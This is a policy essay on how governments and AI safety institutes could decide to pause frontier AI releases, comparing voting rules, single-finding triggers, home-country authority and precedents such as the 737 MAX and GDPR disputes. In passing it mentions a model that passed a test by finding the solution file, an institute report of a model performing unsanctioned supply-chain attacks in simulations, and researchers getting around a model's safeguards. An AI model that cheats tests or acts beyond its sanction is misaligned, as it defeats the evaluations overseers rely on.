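### The AI Act's safeguard procedure

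Articles 79 to 81 of the EU's AI Act set out a procedure that a single national authority can start. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products that use AI, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models behind them.

Under *Article 79* (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a national authority that finds a system in breach of the Act orders the company to correct it or take it off the market within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and sends its evidence and the company's arguments to the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must also restrict the system.

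One objection is enough to bring in the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide. If it upholds the measure, every member state must follow, and if it rejects the measure, the first country must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits, the deadlines are 30 days for an objection and 60 days for the decision.

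This arrangement is good for containing one authority's mistake, because the ban covers only one country while the others consider it, and a neutral body settles any dispute. But an objection doesn't suspend the national ban, so a mistaken ban can last six months, long enough for open-weight rivals to catch up. A ban in one country also does little to contain a model whose weights are about to become public everywhere.

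National authorities also have fewer grounds for using the procedure than the Act's original timetable implied. An amending law of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The law also prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the shorter deadlines apply to prohibited practices.

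### How long a pause lasts and who can lift it

The cases differ mainly in what happens if nobody votes or objects:

| Procedure | Who starts it | If the others do nothing | What it takes to change that | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | Any member state | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 votes against | 12 hours |
| Test ban inspection: start | Any member state | It doesn't start | 30 of 51 votes in favour | 96 hours |
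| Test ban inspection: continuation | The inspectors, by reporting | It continues | 26 of 51 votes against | 72 hours |
| Iran snapback | Any state in the deal | Sanctions return | 9 of 15 votes for relief, with no veto | 30 days |
| AI Act safeguard procedure | One national authority | The ban stands and spreads | One objection, then a Commission decision | 3 months to object, 6 to decide |
| MIRI draft: emergency change of limits | The Director-General | The change lapses | Approval by both the US and China | 30 days |

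For an AI trigger, the best default changes as evidence arrives. At the earlier illustrative rates and a 10% prior, the probability of a crossing is 47% when the first institute files a positive finding and no other has reported. Each negative finding that follows lowers it:

| Negative findings since the first positive one | Probability of a crossing | Continuing the pause is worthwhile if a missed crossing is at least |
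|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm |
| One | 16% | 5.1 times as bad |
| Two | 4.2% | 23 times as bad |
| Three | 1.0% | 103 times as bad |
| Four | 0.2% | 461 times as bad |

The best argument for this trigger is that the first positive finding arrives before any other institute has disagreed with it. If the other four institutes later disagree, that finding becomes weak evidence. A cautious government can therefore be right to pause the model on the day the finding arrives and right to lift the pause two weeks later.

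The table also suggests how many negative findings should be required to lift a pause. If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, two are enough. At a ratio of 100 it takes three, and at 1,000 four are too few. Lifting a pause should therefore require more negative findings for a biological threshold than for most cyber thresholds. It should also require more if the institutes use similar tests, because each finding then adds less information.

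A second positive finding raises the probability from 47% to 88%, which justifies a longer pause over a wide range of costs. A simple rule would therefore be to pause the model for, say, 14 days after the first credible finding, and to let the pause lapse unless a second institute has confirmed the finding by then. Two weeks is a guess, since the right period depends on how fast a second institute can get access and run its own tests.

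If all five institutes report in time, this version of the trigger leads to a lasting pause whenever at least two of them report positive findings, which gives it the two-of-five quota that the four basic rules lack. The drawback is that it would also pause some harmless models, usually briefly. At the illustrative rates, 33% of harmless models would face a short pause that lapses, and 8% would face a lasting one. A credibility test that rejects four in five mistaken findings would cut these figures to 9% and 0.4%.

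Automatic expiry gives an advantage to whoever can delay. A developer could take ten days to provide access to the model, or the other institutes could leave it untested. The clock should stop while the developer withholds access, and at least two other institutes should have to begin testing as soon as the pause starts.

A pause on releasing open weights also shouldn't expire by default, because the institutes might run out of time and nobody can undo the release. The pause should continue until enough institutes vote to lift it, with a fixed date for the vote so that they can't avoid it.

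Finally, the rule should limit repeated filings. If five institutes filed one after another, each with its own 14-day pause, they could hold back a model for 70 days without confirming each other's results. A second finding on the same threshold should count as confirmation if it arrives during the first pause. If it arrives after that pause has lapsed, it should start a new pause only if it contains evidence the other institutes haven't examined.

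## A majority of institutes decides

A majority rule keeps a single mistaken institute from stopping a release, because a pause needs positive findings from more than half of the institutes.

A majority rule needs to specify who votes, whether all votes count equally, how to treat an institute with no finding and how to break a tie. It also needs to set a voting date and hold the model back until then. The ten-member international network is the most likely panel, and these choices would determine the outcome of many of its closer votes.

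### Who has a seat

The network was not designed to vote on models. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted before its first meeting that it had no formal procedure for making decisions. They proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members and vote on the network's own business. Countries whose governments are just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join discussions but not vote. Observers, such as companies and universities, would help with particular projects. A vote to pause a model would often involve deciding how much risk is acceptable, a question Adan and colleagues advise the network to avoid because it concerns values more than measurement.

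France and the European Union each have a seat, although the EU's AI Office also acts for France. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. If votes represent populations, giving France its own vote counts the French twice. If votes add evidence, France should vote whenever its institute has run its own tests, but not when it has only read the AI Office's report. The second view suits a capability threshold better, because a model's abilities don't depend on how many people a government represents.

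China has no seat in the network, although members test Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Adan and colleagues suggest making China an associate or admitting individual Chinese institutions as observers, but neither associates nor observers would have a vote. Beijing would have little reason to stop a Chinese developer over a vote it couldn't take part in. Other governments may also doubt that the votes are purely technical. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

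The members also differ greatly in size. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its parent ministry, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 models. CAISI has $11 million, with $28 million requested for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

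Figures for the smaller institutes mostly come from commentators and are less reliable. The personal website hey.paris gives A$29.9 million for Australia's institute. Another, veda.ng (2026), gives about 23 staff for Japan's, S$10 million a year for Singapore's and a pledge of C$50 million for Canada's. Clear figures for France, Kenya and South Korea are hard to find.

Weighting votes by size would be a mistake. If votes followed these staff numbers, Britain could outvote the EU's safety unit and Japan together, and the panel would miss whatever the British institute missed. It makes more sense to look at what each institute did with the disputed model.

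### Institutes that could not test the model

Many members will have no finding of their own. Adan and colleagues advise against sharing unreleased models across the whole network. The material is sensitive, developers and the leading institutes probably prefer bilateral deals, and the network can't make a company comply. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to demand access where necessary, but most members can't.

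Suppose only the American, British and EU institutes can test a model before release, and all three find it dangerous. If the rule requires more than half of all ten members, three is too few, and the developer may release the model. The rule should therefore require more than half of the institutes that have a finding.

Majority voting needs a quorum, the minimum participation for a valid vote, because otherwise one institute could decide alone. A quorum based on attendance is easy to abuse. If six of ten members must attend, and five want a pause, four oppose it and one is absent, the four can prevent the pause by staying away too. It would be better to count an institute as present once it has tested the model, whether or not it votes, and to require at least three such institutes. If fewer than three have tested the model by the deadline, the release should wait, since developers would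 otherwise gain from keeping institutes out.

### One split, different outcomes

The following positions are invented. The UK, the EU, France, Canada and Australia vote for a pause. The US, Japan, South Korea and Singapore vote against it. Kenya abstains. Only the UK, the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore ran their own tests, while the other voters read those institutes' reports.

| How the panel counts | For a pause | Against | Outcome |
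|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, more than half of votes cast | 5 | 4 | Pause |
| Equal votes, more than half of all ten members | 5 | 4 | No pause |
| France and the EU share one vote | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Votes only for institutes that ran their own tests | 2 | 3 | No pause |
| Full vote for testing, half for reading reports | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| Two thirds of votes cast needed for a pause | 5 | 4 | No pause |
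| Two thirds of votes cast needed for a release | 5 | 4 | Pause |

With equal votes, the pause passes by one vote, but three of the five votes for it come from institutes that ran no tests. At the earlier illustrative rates (80% detection, 10% false alarms), five positive and four negative independent findings would multiply the odds of a crossing by 80. The two positive and three negative findings based on tests multiply them by 0.70. Treating the other institutes' votes as independent test results therefore inflates the multiplier more than a hundredfold.

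Giving votes only to testers avoids this, but it excludes people who may be able to judge what the results mean. An Australian specialist who has read the full logs can judge as well as the person who ran the test whether a simulated network counts as a "reasonably hardened" target. The panel could let only the testers decide what the model did, and let everyone who has read the logs vote on whether that meets the threshold.

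A two-thirds requirement makes a pause harder if it applies to pausing and easier if it applies to release. With five institutes, requiring two thirds for a pause means that four must report positive findings. This rule detects only 74% of crossings, compared with 94% for a simple majority. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, the rule is worth considering only when a missed crossing does less than about a third as much harm as a false alarm. If release requires two thirds, four institutes must report negative findings, so two positive findings are enough for a pause. This is the two-of-five quota that did well across a wide range of assumptions about these harms. Governments could therefore adopt that quota in a familiar form by requiring a two-thirds majority to release a disputed model.

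The rule for ties also has a large effect on error rates. Suppose four institutes vote, with the same individual error rates as before. If a tie means no pause, the panel misses 18% of crossings and pauses 0.4% of harmless models. If a tie means a pause, it misses 2.7% and pauses 5.2%. With a 10% prior probability of a crossing, pausing on a tie does less expected harm once a missed crossing is about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Giving the network's coordinator a casting vote would let Britain decide ties. A further test by another institute would at least add evidence.

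### Voting on the conditions or on the verdict

Many thresholds combine several conditions. Suppose a model crosses a biological threshold if it gives real help beyond existing tools and a novice could use that help. Three institutes judge it as follows:

| Institute | Real help? | Usable by a novice? | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
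| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each institute's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not, because most institutes accept each condition for a pause while most reject the pause that those conditions together require. The developer must therefore pause if the panel votes on the conditions, but the release goes ahead if the panel votes directly on whether to pause.

The problem first attracted attention in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of a court that must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. They prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike and treat all propositions alike, and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything that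 follows from them.

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. It can let one member settle the matter, which gives up equal treatment of members. It can also rely on its members disagreeing in a simple way. If the institutes can be lined up by strictness so that those answering yes to any given question are all at one end, an odd number of them can vote on every question without contradiction. But B doubts that novices could use the model's help and C doubts that the model gives any, so neither is simply stricter than the other.

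The panel could also avoid the contradiction by requiring a larger majority, but it might then reach no conclusion. For three linked questions, List and Pettit's result requires a majority of more than two thirds. In the example, each majority is exactly two thirds, so none passes and the panel reaches no conclusion on any of the questions. A threshold of "at least two thirds" would allow the contradiction again.

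For a safety threshold of this kind, voting on the conditions is usually better. Suppose each of the three institutes is right about each condition 80% of the time, with independent errors:

| The model meets | Paused if they vote on the verdict | Paused if they vote on the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions (a crossing) | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| One condition | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 1.1% |

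Verdict voting misses more crossings than condition voting because an institute that wrongly judges one condition unmet votes that the model has not crossed, so its correct judgement on the other condition doesn't count. Suppose 10% of models have crossed and all the rest meet exactly one condition, which is the least favourable case for condition voting. Condition voting still does less expected harm if a missed crossing is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

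The difference reverses when a threshold contains "or", as OpenAI's "Critical" biology threshold does. If one institute affirms only the first route, another affirms only the second and a third denies both, a majority believes the model has crossed the threshold, but neither route has a majority. Verdict voting is then more cautious, but it also raises more false alarms. At the same accuracy and a 10% prior, it is worth using only if a missed crossing is at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm.

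Some people will still object to condition voting, and a good example for them comes from List and Pettit's own material. Three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each condition. An AI panel that worked this way could pause a model that no institute believed had crossed the threshold. A minister would struggle to defend that in public, however good the statistics. The rule could prevent this by requiring at least one institute to affirm all the conditions.

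People also disagree about which questions come first. An institute that is convinced the model is harmless may reject a condition just to reach the conclusion it believes is right. Whoever drafts the threshold can also influence the result by choosing how to divide it into conditions. The agreement should fix the conditions before testing, and all the institutes should judge the same answers from the model. If B is thinking of help that only an expert could follow, and C of simple instructions that anyone could find elsewhere, their two yes votes don't show that the model gives a novice usable help.

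A better experiment could remove the need to vote on the conditions separately. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Luca Righetti for a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons. A safe version could give novices harmless laboratory tasks and compare those who use the model with those who use existing tools. If the model users did much better, the trial would show both that the model's help was real and that novices could use it. Such a trial takes time, though, and the institutes could still disagree about whether the harmless tasks were similar enough to weapons work.

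### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty that would give a network of institutes authority to pause a model's development. The treaty would apply above a threshold of training compute that the institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would test models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure its development stopped. The members would need to include the United States and China.

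An earlier version, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), would have the institutes decide when AI has come too close to escaping human control. It suggests that developers might have to show that the risk is below, say, 0.002% a year. No institute can measure a risk that small with current tests, so their votes would be based mostly on opinion.

The 2025 paper gives the institutes no voting rule, quorum or procedure for disagreements. Its wording also allows two opposite defaults. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development if the institutes "determine" that it does. Suppose two of the five institutes find an unacceptable risk and three do not. Under the first wording, development could not continue, because two institutes remain unconvinced. Under the second,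 it could continue, because three of the five have made no such determination.

It is also unclear who would cast China's vote. Scholefield and colleagues note that China has no official national institute, though five institutions between them do similar work. The treaty would have to name one of them or specify how they share a vote.

They also expect institutes to recognise each other's results, since some may get full access only to models developed in their own country. This is a practical way to deal with limited access, but it undermines majority voting. If nine institutes adopt the finding of the one in the developer's country, the vote is ten to nothing, but that institute has in effect decided alone.

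Governments may have to settle such details in a hurry. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties and giving institutes formal crisis mandates in advance. These treaties need to include voting rules, which are hard to negotiate once everyone knows which model is in dispute.

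### When only one institute finds the right test

If four institutes run familiar hacking puzzles and find little, while a fifth builds better tools and watches the model complete an attack, the four would outvote the fifth under a simple majority rule.

A majority vote could often miss threshold crossings that involve new abilities. If each of five institutes independently has a 20% chance of finding the test that reveals a crossing, at least one finds it 67% of the time, but three or more find it only 5.8% of the time. A majority would therefore miss most of the crossings that at least one institute had discovered.

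Supporters of majority voting can reply that institutes should reproduce a finding before it counts. The other four would then run the fifth institute's test instead of relying on their own. If reproduction works nine times out of ten and the institutes accept the result, the panel catches about 60% of crossings instead of 5.8%. The other institutes would usually fail to reproduce a false success, such as one where the model found the solution file.

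The reply is good, but it changes the rule. Once the other institutes agree to follow any finding they can reproduce, one discovery is enough to stop a model, much as under the single-finding trigger. The main difference is that the trigger stops the model while the institutes check the finding. A majority rule offers the same protection only if the release is delayed while they try to reproduce it.

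Reproduction can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the finding is correct. The other institutes may lack access to the model, or the institute that made the finding may refuse to share a classified test. If half of all correct positive findings were lost this way, an institute's effective detection rate would fall from 80% to 40%, low enough for a majority to miss most crossings. The panel should therefore discard a finding only if a proper attempt to reproduce it fails, and the release should be delayed if nobody could make the attempt.

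The network's present guidance won't help much with the attempt. An institute that finds an ability everyone else missed will often have built a new evaluation, and *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists building new evaluations as outside its scope.

Smaller institutes could be especially useful here. According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change the next step. By that standard, an institute that can run only one test should try to reproduce the disputed finding, because a fourth run of the standard puzzles would add little.

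The institutes must then vote on the reproduced result, not on whether their own tests found the same thing. They may still disagree about what the result means, but they could discover some of that disagreement before they have to decide on a real model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, governments and others file their planned responses to specified scenarios. Institutes could likewise file how they would vote. One scenario might be a model that completes a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, with no defenders present. If five institutes filed three different answers, they would know they had to rewrite the threshold before using it.

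## The home country's institute decides

Under the lead-authority rule, the institute in the developer's home country makes the decision alone. This avoids two problems with a vote, which requires several institutes to have tested the model and can still end in a tie. It also lets the home country veto either a release or a pause.

A written version of the rule needs a deadline. If the home institute misses it, the decision could sensibly pass to the other institutes. The rule must also name the body that decides. In the United States, CAISI tests models, the NSA sets the cyber threshold, and the Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic. If any of them can decide for the home country, its government can ignore its own testers. That would be harder if the rule required a named institute to give the other members a written finding with its reasons.

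### What counts as home

There are four obvious ways to define a developer's home, and each has a weakness:

| Definition | In its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The people who can order a pause usually work there | A laboratory and its parent company may have headquarters in different countries |
| Incorporation | Anyone can look it up | The company may do no work there |
| Place of training | That government can physically stop a training run | A run can use data centres in several countries, and the location hardly matters once the model is finished |
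| Place of first release | People there face the risk first | The developer chooses it, and an online release can reach most of the world at once |

Anthropic's home country is the United States whether the test is headquarters, incorporation or place of first release. Google DeepMind is harder to assign because its headquarters are in London but its parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation run from California. ByteDance runs its business from Beijing, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, which would be a poor choice of lead authority for a frontier model.

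EU data protection law has a more useful test. Under Article 4(16) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's main establishment is its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out. For AI, the home country could be the one where the people who control the model's weights and can order a halt have their offices. Google DeepMind's home country would then depend on whether people in London or California make the final decision on a release.

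The agreement should fix the home country when training starts, so that a later reorganisation can't change the lead authority. A developer could still move before then. The agreement should also cover modified models. If a Brazilian company retrains an open-weight Chinese model and publishes the result, the original developer can't stop it, so Brazil should count as the home country.

Some developers have no home institute that could make the decision. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates is not a member of the international network. A Chinese institute would take the lead on Moonshot's Kimi K3, although China has not designated an official one, and the joint British and American assessment would only be advisory. American officials who support the rule for Anthropic's models may be less willing to accept it for Moonshot's.

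### The case for the home institute

The home institute usually has the best access. It can meet the developer's engineers, ask for a version without safeguards and have the company retrain the model for a test. Developers also have less reason to worry that their secrets will reach a foreign government.

Classified knowledge can help too. An intelligence agency may know better than anyone how well real networks are defended, which helps in judging whether a simulated network resembles a "reasonably hardened" target. But if the agency can't show its evidence to the other institutes, they can't check its reasoning and have to trust a government that may have other motives.

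The home government can also enforce a decision. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after one letter from the US government, while a foreign government could have blocked them only in its own market. Usually only the home government, or the government of the country where the data centre is, can stop a training run or a company's in-house use of a model. This is a very good reason to have the home government carry out a pause, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to pause. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad. A home government could likewise promise to enforce the decision of an international panel.

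The rule gives the developer one answer by one date, with no need for a quorum and no risk of a tie. But a single institute is more likely than a majority of five equally good ones both to pause a safe model and to clear a dangerous one.

### Who bears the cost

The home country may also weigh the two errors differently from everyone else. It gets much of the tax revenue, jobs and strategic advantage that the developer brings, while a cyberattack or a pandemic could do most of its damage in other countries. People in those countries can't vote out the government that let the model go ahead.

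Let *a* be the share of the harm from a missed crossing that falls on the home country, and *b* its share of the cost of a false alarm. If its government counts only its own losses, it replaces the true cost ratio *M*/*F* with

(*a*/*b*) × *M*/*F*

With a 10% prior, a pause in the running example is worthwhile if the cost ratio is above 12.8. Suppose the true ratio is 20, so the developer should pause. If the home country bears 25% of the harm from a missed crossing and 75% of the cost of a false alarm, its own ratio is only 6.7, and it lets the release go ahead. If harm fell in proportion to population, the American share would be about 4%, and the ratio would drop to 1.1. The government can therefore make the wrong choice for the world even if the institute reports exactly what it found.

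A government that is too lenient about a worldwide release could be too strict about foreign access, because its own companies keep the model when a pause applies only to foreigners. Suppose the true ratio is 6, which is too low to justify a pause. If the home country still bears 25% of the harm but only 10% of the cost, its own ratio is 15, and it orders the pause.

These figures are invented, and real governments do care about their allies and their reputation. A home government can correct for much of the bias by sharing its evidence and listening to objections, but the rule doesn't require it to do either.

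### The 2026 access dispute

In 2026 the US government took on much of this role without any agreement that gave it one.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees.

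The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and it replied that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company's response to the problems had led to the controls. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process based on technical facts.

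Read literally, the order also covered foreign evaluators. AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, could not have used the model to check whether Amazon's finding justified a pause.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June. In exchange, the company promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies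 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

On 1 September Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5.1 went to the public, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. American testers received Mythos 5.1 before its release, but AISI did not. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The company said that only a set of US organisations had access so far and that it was working with the government to add others, including international partners. AISI could presumably still use Fable 5.1 like any customer,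 but that version blocks many of the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability.

AISI had better access to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before the public release with the filters against cyber misuse turned off (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cyber ability. Within about a week, one American developer gave the British institute its most capable model and another did not.

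On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, so the official's claim can be true only if American testers went first both times.

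Protecting American systems is a reason for the United States to test first, perhaps by a few weeks, while the companies' nationality is a reason for the US government to decide who tests at all. Neither reason is relevant to whether a model has crossed a threshold.

It's unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the request, but the first report of the request came more than three weeks after the model's release. Officials may have asked earlier in private, or Anthropic may have been cautious after what happened in June.

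The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. The Straits Times reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. Butcher said that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change, and that it restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the US government had been deciding whether Google DeepMind, a London laboratory, could show its models to a British institute.

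The reversal seems to have held, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't disable those safeguards, so OpenAI must have cooperated, though this doesn't prove that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. No new American restriction on AISI had come to light by early December.

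The episode matters for every decision rule because a government that controls access to the model can become the lead authority regardless of the agreement's terms. Suppose five institutes have agreed to follow the strictest finding, but only the home institute gets the model. Its finding is then the strictest because it is the only one. Under the single-finding trigger, only the home institute can file. If the rule is a majority of the institutes with a finding, the home institute decides alone unless the agreement requires a quorum. In that case, the home government can delay a release by keeping the others out.

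The home country's institute can also end up deciding just because it tests the model first. If a developer gives the US government the full 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows, and plans its release for day 35, foreign institutes have five days with the model. They can rerun their standard tests in that time but can hardly build new ones.

The September request apparently had no legal force, but after June a developer had good reason to treat a White House request as more than advice. The October change wasn't based on a law either, so the same administration or a later one could reverse it again.

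### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the country where an aircraft is designed takes the lead in certifying it and monitoring its safety. Other countries usually rely on that work, but each can close its own airspace to the aircraft. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the lead authority was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down. Regulators reacted to the second crash in this order:

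| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China, then Indonesia | Ground the aircraft |
| 11 March 2019 | United States | Tells other authorities that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, the UK, the EU | Close their airspace to it |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada, then the United States | Ground it |
| 18 November 2020 | United States | Allows it to return, after changes |
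| 20 January 2021 | Canada | Allows it to return |
| 27 January 2021 | The EU and the UK | Allow it to return |
| 2 December 2021 | China | Approves the changes |
| 13 January 2023 | China | First commercial flight by a Chinese airline |

On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding and pointed out that no other authority had sent it data that would justify one. The other authorities had decided that two crashes of a new aircraft within five months were reason enough. The FAA grounded the aircraft a day later, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that suggested the two crashes were similar. Its wait for evidence is defensible, and the two-day delay did no harm.

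Deferring to the lead regulator had done far more harm after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. It relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only a year later, from a US House committee. No major regulator grounded the aircraft in the 132 days between the crashes. The FAA had the best information but underestimated the danger, and the other regulators had no analysis of their own that might have corrected the error.

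The FAA also learned less from its access to Boeing than one would expect. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing employees had done much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. A home institute that relies on a developer's tests could also know too little to judge the developer's work independently.

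The second time, the European Union reviewed the changes itself instead of deferring to the United States. It let the aircraft return 70 days after the United States did, with some conditions of its own. China took over a year to approve the changes, and its airlines waited another year before flying the aircraft. Trade tensions with Washington may have contributed to the long delay, so it isn't simply a measure of caution.

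The grounding of the 737 MAX suggests that countries can successfully challenge a lead authority, but doing so may be harder with AI. China could ground the plane because Chinese airlines already operated about a quarter of those in service. Foreign regulators could also see the crashes for themselves. A country that the home government denies access to an unreleased model has no evidence of its own. Closing its market may not protect it, because an attacker abroad can use the model against its hospitals and banks.

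### The EU's one-stop shop

Data protection authorities in the EU have a formal way to overrule a lead authority. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. For many American technology companies, that authority is Ireland's. Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out how the others can challenge it:

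1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what risks the draft would create for people's rights.
3. The lead can revise the draft, in which case the others get two more weeks. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit.
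4. The Board has a month, or two in a complex case, to reach a binding decision by a two-thirds majority.
5. If it can't, it has another two weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie.
6. The lead issues the final decision within a month, following the Board's.

The Irish authority opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. The Board received the dispute in June 2021 and decided it on 28 July, in Binding Decision 1/2021. It found additional breaches, corrected how Ireland had calculated the fine and told Ireland to set a higher one. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

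The case shows how differently a lead authority and its peers can judge the same facts. A larger fine isn't necessarily more accurate, though, and WhatsApp has challenged the Board's decision in court. In another case, Ireland proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States, but the Board required one, which was set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

Most of the delay in the WhatsApp case came before the challenge, because Ireland took two years to produce a draft and the Board needed less than two months. Even so, the GDPR's steps from draft to final decision can take about four and a half months. An AI board on that timetable could still be arguing about a model when its successor came out, so it would need deadlines set in days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 81 days after the June order against Mythos 5.

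This arrangement would also give much the same results as a majority rule. Suppose that on a panel of five, the home institute reports a negative finding and three others report positive ones. The three fall short of two thirds in the first vote, but they can wait for the second and win by simple majority. In the running example, only two institutes report positive findings, so they lose both votes. The two-thirds stage gives the two sides a reason to compromise, since a decision that four institutes can accept comes sooner. The main advantage over an ordinary majority rule is that nobody has to vote on the many models to which no institute objects.

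In an emergency, Article 66 lets any authority act in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead. It can then ask the Board for an urgent decision, which needs only a simple majority within two weeks. Hamburg's authority tried this in May 2021, when it barred Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The Board declined to extend the ban and asked Ireland to investigate instead. Norway succeeded in 2023, after it temporarily banned Meta's targeted advertising that relied on two disputed legal grounds. That October, the Board told Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

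Emergency measures that apply only within a country's borders suit data protection, because a country can protect its residents by ordering a company to stop using their data. For AI, the emergency measure has to reach the developer. The home government could promise that if two foreign institutes file reasoned objections, it will hold the release for two weeks while a panel decides. This would keep most of the advantages of a lead authority, including its power to enforce, and still let foreign institutes stop a release before it is too late.

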